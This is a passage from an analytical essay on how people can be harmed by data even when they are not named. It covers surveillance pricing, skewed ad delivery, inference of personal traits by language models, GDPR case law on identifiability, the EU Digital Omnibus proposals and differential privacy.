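Johnston, an Australian privacy consultant, collected cases showing how people can be harmed while they stay anonymous. Researchers found that Melbourne travel-card data with no names attached could reveal patterns of young children travelling without an adult, which a predator could use. Anti-abortion activists sent adverts to the phones of women entering clinics. A drug company used Google search data to target adverts for opioid painkillers at people with chronic pain.

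Facebook once altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread. Cornell University's ethics board decided that the university's researchers were not directly engaged in human research, partly because they did not know who the users were. People who saw fewer positive posts used only about 0.1% fewer positive words themselves, but users could still fairly object to the board's reasoning, because an experiment on someone's mood can harm them even if the experimenter doesn't know their name.

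Johnston overstates the case when she treats the ability to single someone out as a harm in itself, because the fact that others *could* track or target that person only creates a risk of harm. A shopping site that remembers what is in a basket also singles out the shopper's browser, and shoppers are usually glad it does. Johnston partly concedes this when she distinguishes fraud prevention from behavioural advertising. A more defensible claim is that singling out, like identification, makes many harms possible, so hiding names does not prevent those harms.

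### The case for anonymity

Most of the harms people fear from a file require somebody to connect it to them. An employer cannot sack a worker over a diagnosis, a spouse cannot discover an affair from location data, and a stalker cannot find a victim's home without knowing whose record it is. Gossip, blackmail and arrest warrants also need a name or an equivalent. On this view, recording the path of the person in the parka does little harm if nobody can link it to them.

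Privacy law in many countries treats identification as the harm to prevent. Johnston quotes two Australian scholars who found that their country's law treats "the revealment of identity" as the social harm. This approach usefully encourages companies to remove names, and it lets hospitals and city planners study records without names. If being distinguishable counted as an injury, almost everyone would suffer it constantly, and courts would have trouble telling serious complaints from trivial ones.

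American courts have added a further obstacle, even for people whose names are known. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan, the dealer ran a credit check, and the report from the credit bureau TransUnion warned that his name matched one on a government list. The salesman refused to sell him the car, telling him he was on a "terrorist list". Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files.

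In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) considered 8,185 people whose files carried false alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses during a seven-month period, and the Court held that these people had suffered a harm much like defamation. There was no proof that TransUnion had sent out the files of the other 6,332, so they had no *standing* (the right to bring a case in federal court) to seek damages over the alerts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared their files to an insulting letter left in a desk drawer, writing that "[a] letter that is not sent does not harm anyone".

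The 6,332 also argued that TransUnion might have sent their files out at any moment. Kavanaugh replied that a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver has no claim for damages if she arrives safely. He added that the plaintiffs had not shown that they even knew about the alerts, so many would have first learned that they were supposedly injured when they received compensation. The parka's path looks like an even weaker case, because TransUnion's false alerts were at least attached to people's names.

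### What the desk drawer leaves out

A company can use a profile without sending it anywhere, for example to choose a price, rank search results or alert a guard. Grant's *Your Digital Doppelgänger* argues that most inferences never leave the system that produced them, yet they shape what people see and sometimes which opportunities they get. There is no single traceable event that a court would recognise as a disclosure. Grant finds limited support for a different approach in biometric cases, where courts have treated making a faceprint as significant even if nobody uses it.

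The Supreme Court's reasoning in TransUnion v. Ramirez also helps some anonymous people. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion listed monetary harm among the most obvious concrete injuries, and a shopper whom a site overcharges because of a cookie has suffered one. The shopper has no way to find out about the overcharge, but still loses the money.

*TransUnion* settles who may collect damages in federal court, a narrower question than what counts as harm. The majority accepted that people can seek an order to stop a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk, and took no position on whether distress about a risk could be enough for standing. Citron and Solove note that state courts generally do not require standing. They also argue that judges look for a large injury to one person, although a privacy violation often does a little damage to each of several million people.

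The evidence that TransUnion never sent out the 6,332 files was also limited, because the two sides had agreed on what it sent out in only seven of the 46 months the claim covered. TransUnion sent out about 23% of the files in those months. If it had kept sending out the remaining files at the same rate, about 81% of all the files would have gone out over the whole period. The true share was probably lower, since some people apply for credit much more often than others. Kavanaugh called the plaintiffs' version of this argument serious, but said their lawyers should have proved it. The Court decided the case five to four, and according to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, Clarence Thomas wrote a dissent that the three liberal justices joined.

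### Individual prices

Setting a different price for each customer is the simplest way to cost an anonymous person money. In July 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing tools they sell or use. Its staff published early findings in January 2025, based on documents from six firms, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together the six had at least 250 clients, such as grocers, clothes shops and online casinos.

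Several firms told the FTC (2025) that cookies are important for tracking shoppers whose email address or phone number they don't have. Tracking tools can record how far down a page someone scrolls, which product names they highlight with the mouse and how much of a video they watch. A retailer can then sort shoppers by how much they seem willing to pay.

The staff gave hypothetical examples of this. A site might infer that someone who picks fast delivery for infant formula is a rushed parent who cares less about price, and show new parents more expensive baby thermometers first. A pharmacy might leave regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and send discount codes to customers who seem likely to stop shopping there.

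The staff's findings describe what the pricing tools can do, but not how much anyone overpaid. Some of the companies denied that their products set individual prices. Several reported that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2% to 5%, which could come from higher prices or from more sales. The staff said they were still studying the effect on prices. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) that the outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out the summaries to get a press release before President Trump took office. The timing does look political, though the staff were open that the findings were preliminary.

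Researchers came closer to observing actual prices in a test of the grocery delivery service Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports that 437 shoppers in four cities put the same items from the same shop into their baskets at the same time, without buying them. Almost three quarters of the items had more than one price. According to a Consumer Reports presentation on the website of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, the researchers accepted about 200 complete sets of results. One box of eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79, and the basket total varied by about 7%.

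The presentation also reports that 92% of shoppers paid more than the lowest price and projects a cost of $1,200 a year per household. Both figures sound worse than they are. Shoppers were split into four to eight price groups per shop, so if the groups were equal in size, 75% to 88% of shoppers would pay more than the lowest price. The $1,200 implies a grocery bill of roughly $17,000 a year and a household that is always in the highest-priced group.

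The test did not show that Instacart was using anyone's data. Gizmodo reported that the researchers found no clear link between shoppers' demographics and their prices, and that Instacart said it assigned people to groups at random. If the assignment was random, some shoppers paid extra without anyone having profiled them. Instacart dropped the programme within weeks, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

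Individual pricing can also help buyers. Suppose a seller has a download that costs nothing to copy and two customers, one willing to pay $10 and the other $4. With a single price, the seller earns the most at $10, and the second customer goes without. With individual prices, the second customer gets the download for $4 and the first still pays $10. But if the second customer would pay $6, the most profitable single price is $6, which brings in $12, and individual pricing raises the first customer's price from $6 to $10.

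The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised pricing by randomising the prices that the recruitment site ZipRecruiter charged employers. In their 2023 paper, more than 60% of employers did better under individual prices than under the best single price, but employers as a whole lost out and the company's profit rose by 19%. This is good evidence for both sides of the argument over personalised pricing, though it comes from only one company selling to businesses.

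Legislators have already begun to ban prices based on personal data. New Jersey's governor signed a ban covering groceries in July 2026, which ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026) called one of the strongest in the country. It applies to data from shop sensors and cameras as well as online data, according to MediaPost's *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries* (2026). A bill that would make New York the third state with a ban reached its governor in June, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. The New York City Council voted for its own ban in November, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. If Instacart described its test accurately, such a ban probably would not have stopped it.

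### Who sees the advert

People can also miss out on offers they never knew existed. Facebook used to let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity", so a landlord could hide a flat from people the platform had profiled as Black. It is harder to detect when the platform's delivery system skews who sees an ad, because this can happen even when the advertiser targets everyone.

In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts for different jobs, with the same budget and the same target audience. Facebook's software chose who saw each advert. In the most extreme cases, adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies an audience that was 75% Black. The researchers also made pictures so transparent that people saw a blank square while software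 could still read them. Delivery was still skewed, so users' reactions to the pictures could not have been the cause.

In 2021, Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested whether the software was simply sending job adverts to the people most qualified. They paired similar jobs at companies with different workforces, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. The gender skew persisted on Facebook but did not appear on LinkedIn, which suggests that a platform can avoid it. The skew can also arise without prejudice. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran an advert for science and engineering careers in 191 countries, and over 20% more men than women saw it, mainly because other advertisers bid up the price of reaching young women.

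The people in these studies were not anonymous to Facebook, which knows its users' names. But the advertisers never learned who saw the adverts, and the software could have made the same choices using account numbers. The studies measured only who saw each advert, so nobody knows how many women would have applied for the lumber jobs or got them. A woman who wasn't shown an advert cannot show that she lost a job as a result, though the skew is clear across the whole audience. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing discrimination case with the Justice Department and agreed to build a system that narrows the gap between the people eligible to see a housing advert and those who see it.

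### Feeling watched

Calo's subjective harm starts with a belief about being observed. Many people's beliefs changed in June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting, and the best-known studies of this harm use that moment. Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked page views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views had been rising, but they dropped sharply after the revelations and then kept falling. Penney did not find a comparable drop for less sensitive articles.

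Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker compared Google searches in eleven countries before and after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, using 282 terms that people had rated for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that users thought might get them into trouble with the American government, and outside the United States they also fell for personally sensitive terms. In a 2016 experiment with 255 participants, Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of them about government monitoring. The reminder made some participants who thought most people disagreed with them less willing to voice an opinion.

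The two larger studies observed real behaviour, but they could not randomly assign people to be watched, and interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Stoycheff used random assignment but asked people what they would be willing to say instead of recording what they said.

All three studies also concern an agency that could presumably put names to searches, and none compared named with anonymous monitoring. They show that people hold back when they feel watched by someone who could identify them, but not whether a credible promise of anonymity would remove the effect. Such a promise probably wouldn't help much if people didn't believe it, and tracking has no chilling effect when it goes unnoticed.

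### Guessing traits

Prices, adverts and police alerts often depend on traits that nobody disclosed. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict their traits. Given one gay and one straight man, their model could tell which was which 88% of the time. Their model needed thousands of labelled examples, but a language model can now make such guesses from a few paragraphs, without special training.

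In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues asked nine language models to infer the age, sex, income, location and other attributes of 520 Reddit users from their posts. The first guess from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was marked correct about 85% of the time. In one of their examples, a commuter mentioned a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions that points to Melbourne. Human readers had supplied the correct answers by studying the posts, so the score measures agreement with those readers rather than with verified facts about the users. It also excludes attributes the readers could not work out.

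The result is now an outdated measure of what models can do. The 2026 experiments that traced pseudonymous accounts to named people relied on the same kind of guessing, and even the answers that withheld a name often included enough detail for an advertiser to use.

Some traits are much harder to infer than a home city. Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge personality from Facebook posts and compared the results with the users' own questionnaire answers. The average correlation was 0.29, which accounts for about 8% of the variation between people. Better models will presumably improve on that, though a few posts may not contain much information about someone's personality.

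Confusing these two kinds of inference leads to what Severin Engelmann and Helen Nissenbaum call privacy nihilism. Some privacy scholars fear that AI can infer "everything from everything", which would make it pointless for the law to protect sensitive categories such as health data. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) argues that such claims often rest on *conceptual overfitting*, which means forcing a complex idea to fit data that represent it poorly or not at all. Developers may choose the data because they are easy to get, and then test the model against labels with the same flaw. For example, some models score job applicants' "employability" from video interviews, but employability is far less definite than a postcode. AI's success in predicting protein structures rested on a century of knowledge about proteins, and no comparable theory connects a face on video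 to future performance at work.

Claims about what software can infer need evidence for each trait. But even a weak inference can cause harm if a company acts on it. Suppose software looks for a condition that 2% of people have, catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, it flags 18 correctly and 98 by mistake, so about 84% of the people it flags don't have the condition. If an insurer hides its cheapest policy from everyone flagged, those 98 people lose money because of a condition they don't have.

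A correct guess about someone can also harm them later, if their circumstances change. In 2018 the journalist Gillian Brockell wrote an open letter to technology companies that had detected her pregnancy and kept showing her adverts for baby products after her son was stillborn. Advertisers did not need to know her name to target her this way.

Mistakes are especially hard for an anonymous person to correct. Ramirez could call TransUnion the day after the dealer turned him away and ask for his file, because it was under his name. A customer whom a shop's software has confused with a thief in a similar coat has no reference number to give, and may have to hand over a photograph and identify themselves to get the mistake fixed.

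## Does data protection law cover people who are not named?

If a shop's software mistakes a customer for a thief, the customer would want to see the record and have the shop correct it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to do both, but only for *personal data*. If the record isn't personal data, the customer has no rights over it under the GDPR.

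Most privacy statutes cover only data about identifiable people. Lawmakers wrote the early ones in the 1970s with government files in mind, and those files normally had names on them. The US Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name, number or other identifier. Under American health privacy rules, a hospital can remove eighteen listed kinds of identifier and then share the remaining data almost freely. Once data falls outside a statute's scope, the protections all end at once. An organisation needs no legal ground to use the data, doesn't have to tell anyone, can keep it forever, and has no duty under the statute to report a leak.

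### What the GDPR counts as identifiable

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This can cover people who aren't named, because someone can be identified indirectly, for example through location data or online identifiers such as cookies. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage that isn't binding, organisations deciding whether someone is identifiable should consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out", by themselves or by another person, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

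Lawyers read "singling out" in two ways. In a 2007 opinion, the EU's data protection regulators said that a person is identified once someone can distinguish them from everyone else in a group. They pointed to website tracking, where a company can categorise a visitor and make decisions about them without asking their name. On this reading, which is close to Johnston's idea of individuation, the passenger in the green parka is covered. The other reading relies on the grammar of the recital, which lists singling out as a *means* of identifying someone, so picking out a record counts only if it leads to the person. The article's mention of online identifiers supports the regulators' reading. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, did not have to choose between the two in its main rulings on the subject, because those cases depended on whether somebody could find out who the people were.

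The regulators have applied their reading to cameras in their guidelines on video surveillance. If a shop stores a biometric template (a numerical description of someone's body or face) to recognise a returning visitor, the guidelines treat that visitor as uniquely identified, even if the shop has no name for them. Footage usually shows faces as well, so in Europe the parka's path would very probably be personal data. A parallel directive applies the same definition of personal data to the police.

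The GDPR can cover people who are not named without helping them much. Under Article 11, an organisation that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to collect their identities just to comply. If it can show that it cannot tell which record belongs to a person, that person has no right to see, correct or delete the record unless they supply enough information to find it.

### Who holds the file

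Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected when federal government websites logged his IP address, the number that a provider assigns to an internet connection. The government didn't know whose address it was, but his internet provider did. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the address was personal data for the website operator if the operator had legal means of getting the provider's information. German law seemed to provide such means after a cyberattack. The Court added that a means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

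*EDPS v SRB* (September 2025) arose after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed and an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. The agency sent about 1,100 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and Deloitte had no access to the list linking codes to people. Several people who had commented complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would be involved.

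The Court held that the comments were personal data for the Board, which had the list. They were also personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could realistically work out who had written them, so coded data are not automatically personal for everyone who holds them. The Board still had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, because that duty is judged from the Board's position.

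The earlier *Scania* case (2023) concerned vehicle identification numbers that one company passes to others. A number that the company cannot link to an owner can become personal data if the company gives it to someone who can. It is then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that handed it over.

### One coded file, two holders

Suppose a hospital replaces the names in a file on its diabetic patients with codes, keeps the key, and gives the coded file to an outside analyst who is studying missed appointments for their own project. Each row lists a patient's code, sex, year of birth, postcode area (with 10,000 residents), and the months of their visits.

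The file is personal data for the hospital, because the hospital can look up which patient each code refers to. The hospital needs a legal ground for sharing the file, must tell patients who will receive it, and must answer their requests. The analyst has no key and has signed a contract not to identify anyone. About fifty residents of the area share any given sex and year of birth, so the analyst would struggle to match rows to people. In the analyst's hands, the file is probably not personal data, in which case the analyst has no GDPR duties towards the patients.

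Small changes to the facts can reverse that answer.

| The analyst's situation | Personal data for the hospital? | Personal data for the analyst? |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth only, no key, contract bans re-identification | Yes | Probably not |
| Full birth dates, and a list of residents with birth dates is for sale | Yes | Very likely |
| Year of birth only, but the analyst sells the file to an insurer that can match the visits to its claims | Yes | Yes, indirectly, by the reasoning in *Scania* |

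A legal ban on re-identification also counts towards treating data as non-personal, since it makes identification less likely. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a negotiating draft, gives the example of a 2025 EU regulation that forbids recipients of health data under it to re-identify patients. Counting the ban this way is sensible for honest researchers, but it also helps to remove the legal protection patients would need if someone broke the ban.

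The answer also changes with technology. A language model agent can now trace a pseudonymous account for a few dollars, which hardly counts as disproportionate effort. Coded comments that were anonymous for Deloitte's purposes in 2019 might not be anonymous for a recipient today.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, tabled a package called the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records. It would have added three sentences to Article 4(1). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a law firm's summary, connects them to *Breyer* and *EDPS v SRB*. In short, they provide that:

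- data are not personal for everyone merely because someone else can identify the person
- data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use
- data do not become personal for that organisation merely because a "potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person

Supporters saw this as a clarification of existing law. *EU Digital Omnibus*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, argued that none of the wording was new. That is fair for the first two sentences, which closely follow *EDPS v SRB*, but harder to defend for the third. In the hospital example, the third sentence would give the analyst who sells to the insurer a good argument that the file was never personal data in the analyst's hands, which is the opposite of what *Scania* suggests. A court might reconcile the two by distinguishing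 a potential recipient from an actual one, but by then data brokers would have had years to rely on the more permissive reading.

The proposed sentences also omitted singling out. An advertising company that recognises phones by their identifiers but never learns their owners' names could have argued that it cannot "identify the natural person" and that the GDPR therefore doesn't apply to it.

In a joint press release in February 2026, the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), urged lawmakers not to adopt the proposed change to the GDPR's definition of personal data. They said it went against the case law and would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also objected to letting the Commission decide by technical rules when coded data stop being personal. According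 to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, they thought this would let the Commission determine the scope of the law itself.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, dropped the new definition from their draft within weeks. The digital rights group EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, attributes the deletion to a majority of member states and proposes a new Article 29a instead. That article would have the EDPB publish an opinion on when coding prevents a recipient from identifying people. The opinion would not bind companies or national regulators.

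The May draft of Article 29a would move the words "such as singling out" and "either by the controller or by another person" from the recital into the binding text. That would help people who are tracked without being named. But under a recital in the same draft, each organisation would assess identification by its own "actual technical, organisational and legal capabilities", which is closer to the Commission's approach. If both passages remain in the final text, the Court of Justice will probably have to decide which one matters more.

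The Council of the EU agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the existing definition of personal data and, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), adds wording on pseudonymisation and on when someone is identifiable. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) argues that the definition is unchanged only on the surface and that the new rules are a way to make AI training easier. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though Rudl attributes Germany's vote to concerns about cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. From the opposite side, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised an earlier compromise for moving much of the reform into recitals and guidance while giving the EDPB more power.

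None of this is law yet, and in mid-November an article in netzpolitik.org's series *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned. The Council can't start negotiating with the European Parliament until Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Parliament's civil liberties committee seems unlikely to revive the narrower definition. Its draft report would delete several of the proposed relaxations (Tar, *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, June 2026). Marina Kaljurand, who is helping to draft Parliament's position, also opposes changing the definition (Tar, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, 2026).

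### Rules about what a system does

Some rules avoid much of this argument by regulating what an organisation does to people. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions from people's biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The workplace ban covers an employer that scans call-centre workers' faces for signs of boredom, even if the software identifies them only by staff number.

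These bans still depend on whether a person is identifiable, because the Act defines biometric data as a kind of personal data. The data must also come from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so the bans don't cover software that guesses a person's politics from the slogan on their hat. Similarly, the Commission's guidelines treat guessing a mood from the content of written messages as outside the emotion ban. The ban on sorting people also exempts the categorising of biometric data in law enforcement.

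In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices whether or not the data include a name. In January 2024 it reached a settlement that barred the broker X-Mode Social from selling sensitive location data, such as visits to clinics, places of worship and shelters. X-Mode's data were tied to advertising identifiers. It had agreed to supply one client with data on people in the Columbus, Ohio area who had visited certain kinds of specialist doctor and then a pharmacy. The FTC reached similar settlements in December 2024 with Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla, which had sorted phone owners by sensitive traits inferred from where they went.

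Each order binds only the company that agreed to it, and the legal theory is less secure than the settlements suggest. When the FTC sued another broker, Kochava, a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first complaint in 2023 for failing to show a serious enough injury. The judge let the case go ahead in 2024 only after the FTC added allegations that Kochava also sold data linking devices to names and home addresses. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in January 2025, supported the claims that Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla sold location data without proper consent. But he dissented from the claims about sorting people, arguing that the law doesn't limit the inferences a company may draw from data it obtained lawfully. If that view prevails, the FTC will police how brokers get location data but leave much of the profiling alone.

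Some state laws go further. California's privacy act covers information that could reasonably be linked to a person or household, including inferences used to build a profile. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this applies even to inferences a business draws for its own use. Oregon's definition of personal data covers derived data and devices linked to someone in a household. Virginia's law is weaker on this point because it gives people no right to see or delete pseudonymous data if the company keeps the identifying details separate and secure.

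Washington State's 2023 health data law has the clearest rule about conduct. It forbids anyone to draw a virtual boundary within 2,000 feet of a health care facility in order to track people seeking care, collect health data from them or send them related adverts. This would apply to the anti-abortion adverts sent to phones in clinics, even without proof that the advertiser could have learned a woman's name.

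### What facial recognition bans miss

Most bans on facial recognition define the technology by the part of the body it examines. San Francisco's 2019 ban on use by city agencies covers software that helps to identify or verify a person based on their face. A tool that follows a green parka between cameras does neither, so Veritone can sell its Track tool to police in places with such bans. The Illinois biometric privacy law, the strictest of its kind in the country, covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the face, hand and eye, but expressly excludes physical descriptions such as height, weight and hair colour. Legislators had good reason for the exclusion, since a written description of a suspect might otherwise require consent, but Track lets users search by several of the same attributes.

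Extending the bans to gait or body shape would help only a little, because clothes are not part of anyone's body. A ban could instead cover a function, such as linking images of the same person across cameras without a warrant. San Francisco already has part of this, because the same ordinance requires city departments to get approval from elected supervisors for surveillance technology in general, defined to include software that processes visual or location information capable of being associated with "any individual or group". That definition would probably cover Track, but the approval requirement gives the passenger no rights.

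### Where to put the threshold

One argument for keeping the threshold for personal data high is that a low one would cover too much. *The Law of Everything* (2018), by the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, describes a street in Eindhoven where sensors recorded noise, crowds and the weather to help prevent disorder. Since the aim was to influence how people there behaved, even the weather readings could arguably relate to identifiable people. A law that imposes the same heavy duties on rainfall data and medical records will end up unenforced or absurd. CIPL's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), from a policy centre whose members are mostly companies, argues that too broad a scope diverts limited compliance budgets from the risks that matter to people. A low threshold also weakens the incentive to use coded data, because an analyst who has the same duties with a coded file as with a named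 one has little reason not to ask the hospital for the names.

However, a high threshold for treating data as personal lets companies divide the work so that the one acting on people never holds the key linking codes to names. One firm can keep the customer list, a second can score the coded records, and a third can show the adverts or set the prices. The second and third could claim to be outside the law, though they do most of the things the customer would object to. The CIPL argument doesn't really answer this, because it supports making some duties lighter for coded data but not removing all of them.

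Paul Schwartz and Daniel Solove proposed a graduated version in 2011. They would apply full duties to data about identified people, and only some duties, such as security, where identification is possible but not likely. This would make the law less all-or-nothing, but it still ranks data by how easily someone can be identified. A better test for the lighter tier might be whether the holder uses a record to treat the person it describes differently. The analyst who only calculates how many appointments patients miss would have few duties, while the advertising company would have most of them, even if neither could name anyone. That test would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can check a file for names but has to monitor a company to learn how it uses the codes.

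## Can statistics about a group harm people who are not in the data?

The analyst who studies missed appointments could delete the coded file and publish one finding, for example that young men miss twice as many appointments as other patients. If clinics respond by double-booking young men, a young man who registers next year will wait longer. The hospital has never held a record about him, so he has nothing to see or correct and no breach to complain about.

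In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) imagine a medical study that shows that smoking causes cancer. An insurer reads it and raises a smoker's premium, whether or not the smoker took part in the study. In an earlier version, Dwork (2011) named the smoker Mary and wrote that she is "harmed by the finding", not by her presence in the data. Mary also benefits, because the finding persuades her to join a programme to stop smoking.

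### What differential privacy guarantees

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. A procedure M has this property if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

- D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's record removed or changed.
- M is the procedure that turns the data into a published result. It has to involve chance, for example by adding random noise.
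- S is any set of possible results, such as "the reported cancer rate is above 10%".
- Pr is the probability that the result falls in S, given M's random choices.
- ε (epsilon) limits how far one person can shift that probability. Since e is about 2.718, an ε of 0.1 allows a factor of about 1.105. An ε of zero would force M to behave the same way whatever the data were, which would make it useless.

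The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets and every S, so it protects unusual people as well as typical ones. It also holds no matter what other data an outsider has. If Netflix had released its ratings this way, an outsider with public film reviews could have learned almost nothing more about a subscriber in the data than about one who was left out.

Dwork and Roth illustrate differential privacy with a method that social scientists developed for asking embarrassing questions. Each participant flips a coin in private. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" three quarters of the time, and people whose true answer is no say it one quarter of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

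Suppose a study uses this method to ask 10,000 smokers and 10,000 non-smokers whether they have had lung cancer. In this made-up example, 15% of the smokers and 1% of the non-smokers have had it. An insurer sells cover that pays $50,000 for the disease.

| Group | True rate | Expected "yes" answers | Break-even price of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 15% | 3,250 | $7,500 |
| Non-smokers | 1% | 2,550 | $500 |
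| Both groups together | 8% | 5,800 | $4,000 |

The analyst finds the smokers' rate by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting 0.5, so 0.325 becomes 0.15. The coin flips add an error of roughly two percentage points either way, far too small to hide a gap of 14 points. Someone who saw Mary's own "yes" would raise their estimate of the chance that she had had cancer only from 15% to about 35%.

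Before the study, the insurer had no reason to charge smokers and non-smokers different prices, so Mary paid $4,000. Afterwards, she pays $7,500. If she had not taken part, the answers of the other 9,999 smokers would have led to the same price.

Differential privacy's guarantee compares taking part in a study with staying out of it. If ε is 0.1 and Mary, a smoker, would face a 20% chance of a higher premium without taking part, her participation can raise that chance to at most about 22%. The 20% already includes the study's effect on smokers in general, which differential privacy does not limit.

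A stronger guarantee might promise that nobody knows more about Mary after the study than before. Dwork and Roth explain why this can't work. If an analyst wrongly believes that everyone has two left feet, any useful dataset will change the analyst's view of every person in it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies the theory to the 2020 US census, similarly objects that a before-and-after comparison would treat the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a privacy violation. The insurer can learn about Mary from the study only because it already knows that she smokes, which the people running the study can't control.

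Some computer scientists are uneasy about this exclusion. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang point out that accurate reasoning from other people's records can disclose private information about an individual, and that differential privacy assumes this is not a violation.

### The census and the surname

This assumption became a public dispute in 2021, when the US Census Bureau was preparing to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. A working paper by Kenny and colleagues tested a method that guesses a person's race from their surname and address. It combines the racial mix of everyone with that surname with the racial mix of the neighbourhood. Suppose a county is half Black and half white, and so are the people with a certain surname. The method gives someone with that name a 90% chance of being Black if they live on a block that is 90% Black,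 and a 10% chance if they move to a block that is 10% Black.

Kenny and colleagues tried the method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina. It was as accurate with the protected census data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

Ten researchers, several of whom had helped create the field, replied that this was a mistake and that the surname method "is not a privacy compromise, it is science." In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) compared it to the finding about smoking. Before a 40-year-old smoker was born, doctors already knew that smoking raised the risk of cancer, so they cannot have violated his privacy by learning it. The race prediction changes when a person moves house, which shows that it describes a relationship between names, places and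 race, not a fact taken from anyone's census form.

The reply is right about the census. The Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential, and a prediction that works equally well for people who never returned the form does not expose anyone's answers. The reply also mentions a much more direct failure: the bureau's 2010 protections were roughly equivalent to publishing nearly three quarters of the responses. But the claim that the prediction "is not about the individual" holds only until someone uses it to treat individuals differently, as a landlord does by ignoring applications from people the method marks as probably Black.

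### A minority that decides for everyone

*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, by Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum in Communications of the ACM, describes how the American retailer Target looked for pregnant customers. Analysts identified the distinctive purchases of the few women who had signed up for its baby shower registry, then searched for the same purchases in other customers' records. This let Target score how likely women were to be pregnant even if they had told the company nothing.

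Barocas and Nissenbaum use the term "tyranny of the minority" for the way a few people's disclosures determine what a company can infer about everyone else. Refusing to disclose helps less the more closely the people who do disclose resemble those who don't. Dwork and Roth use the same fact to reassure people that joining a study will do them almost no harm. Barocas and Nissenbaum find it alarming because staying out doesn't protect anyone.

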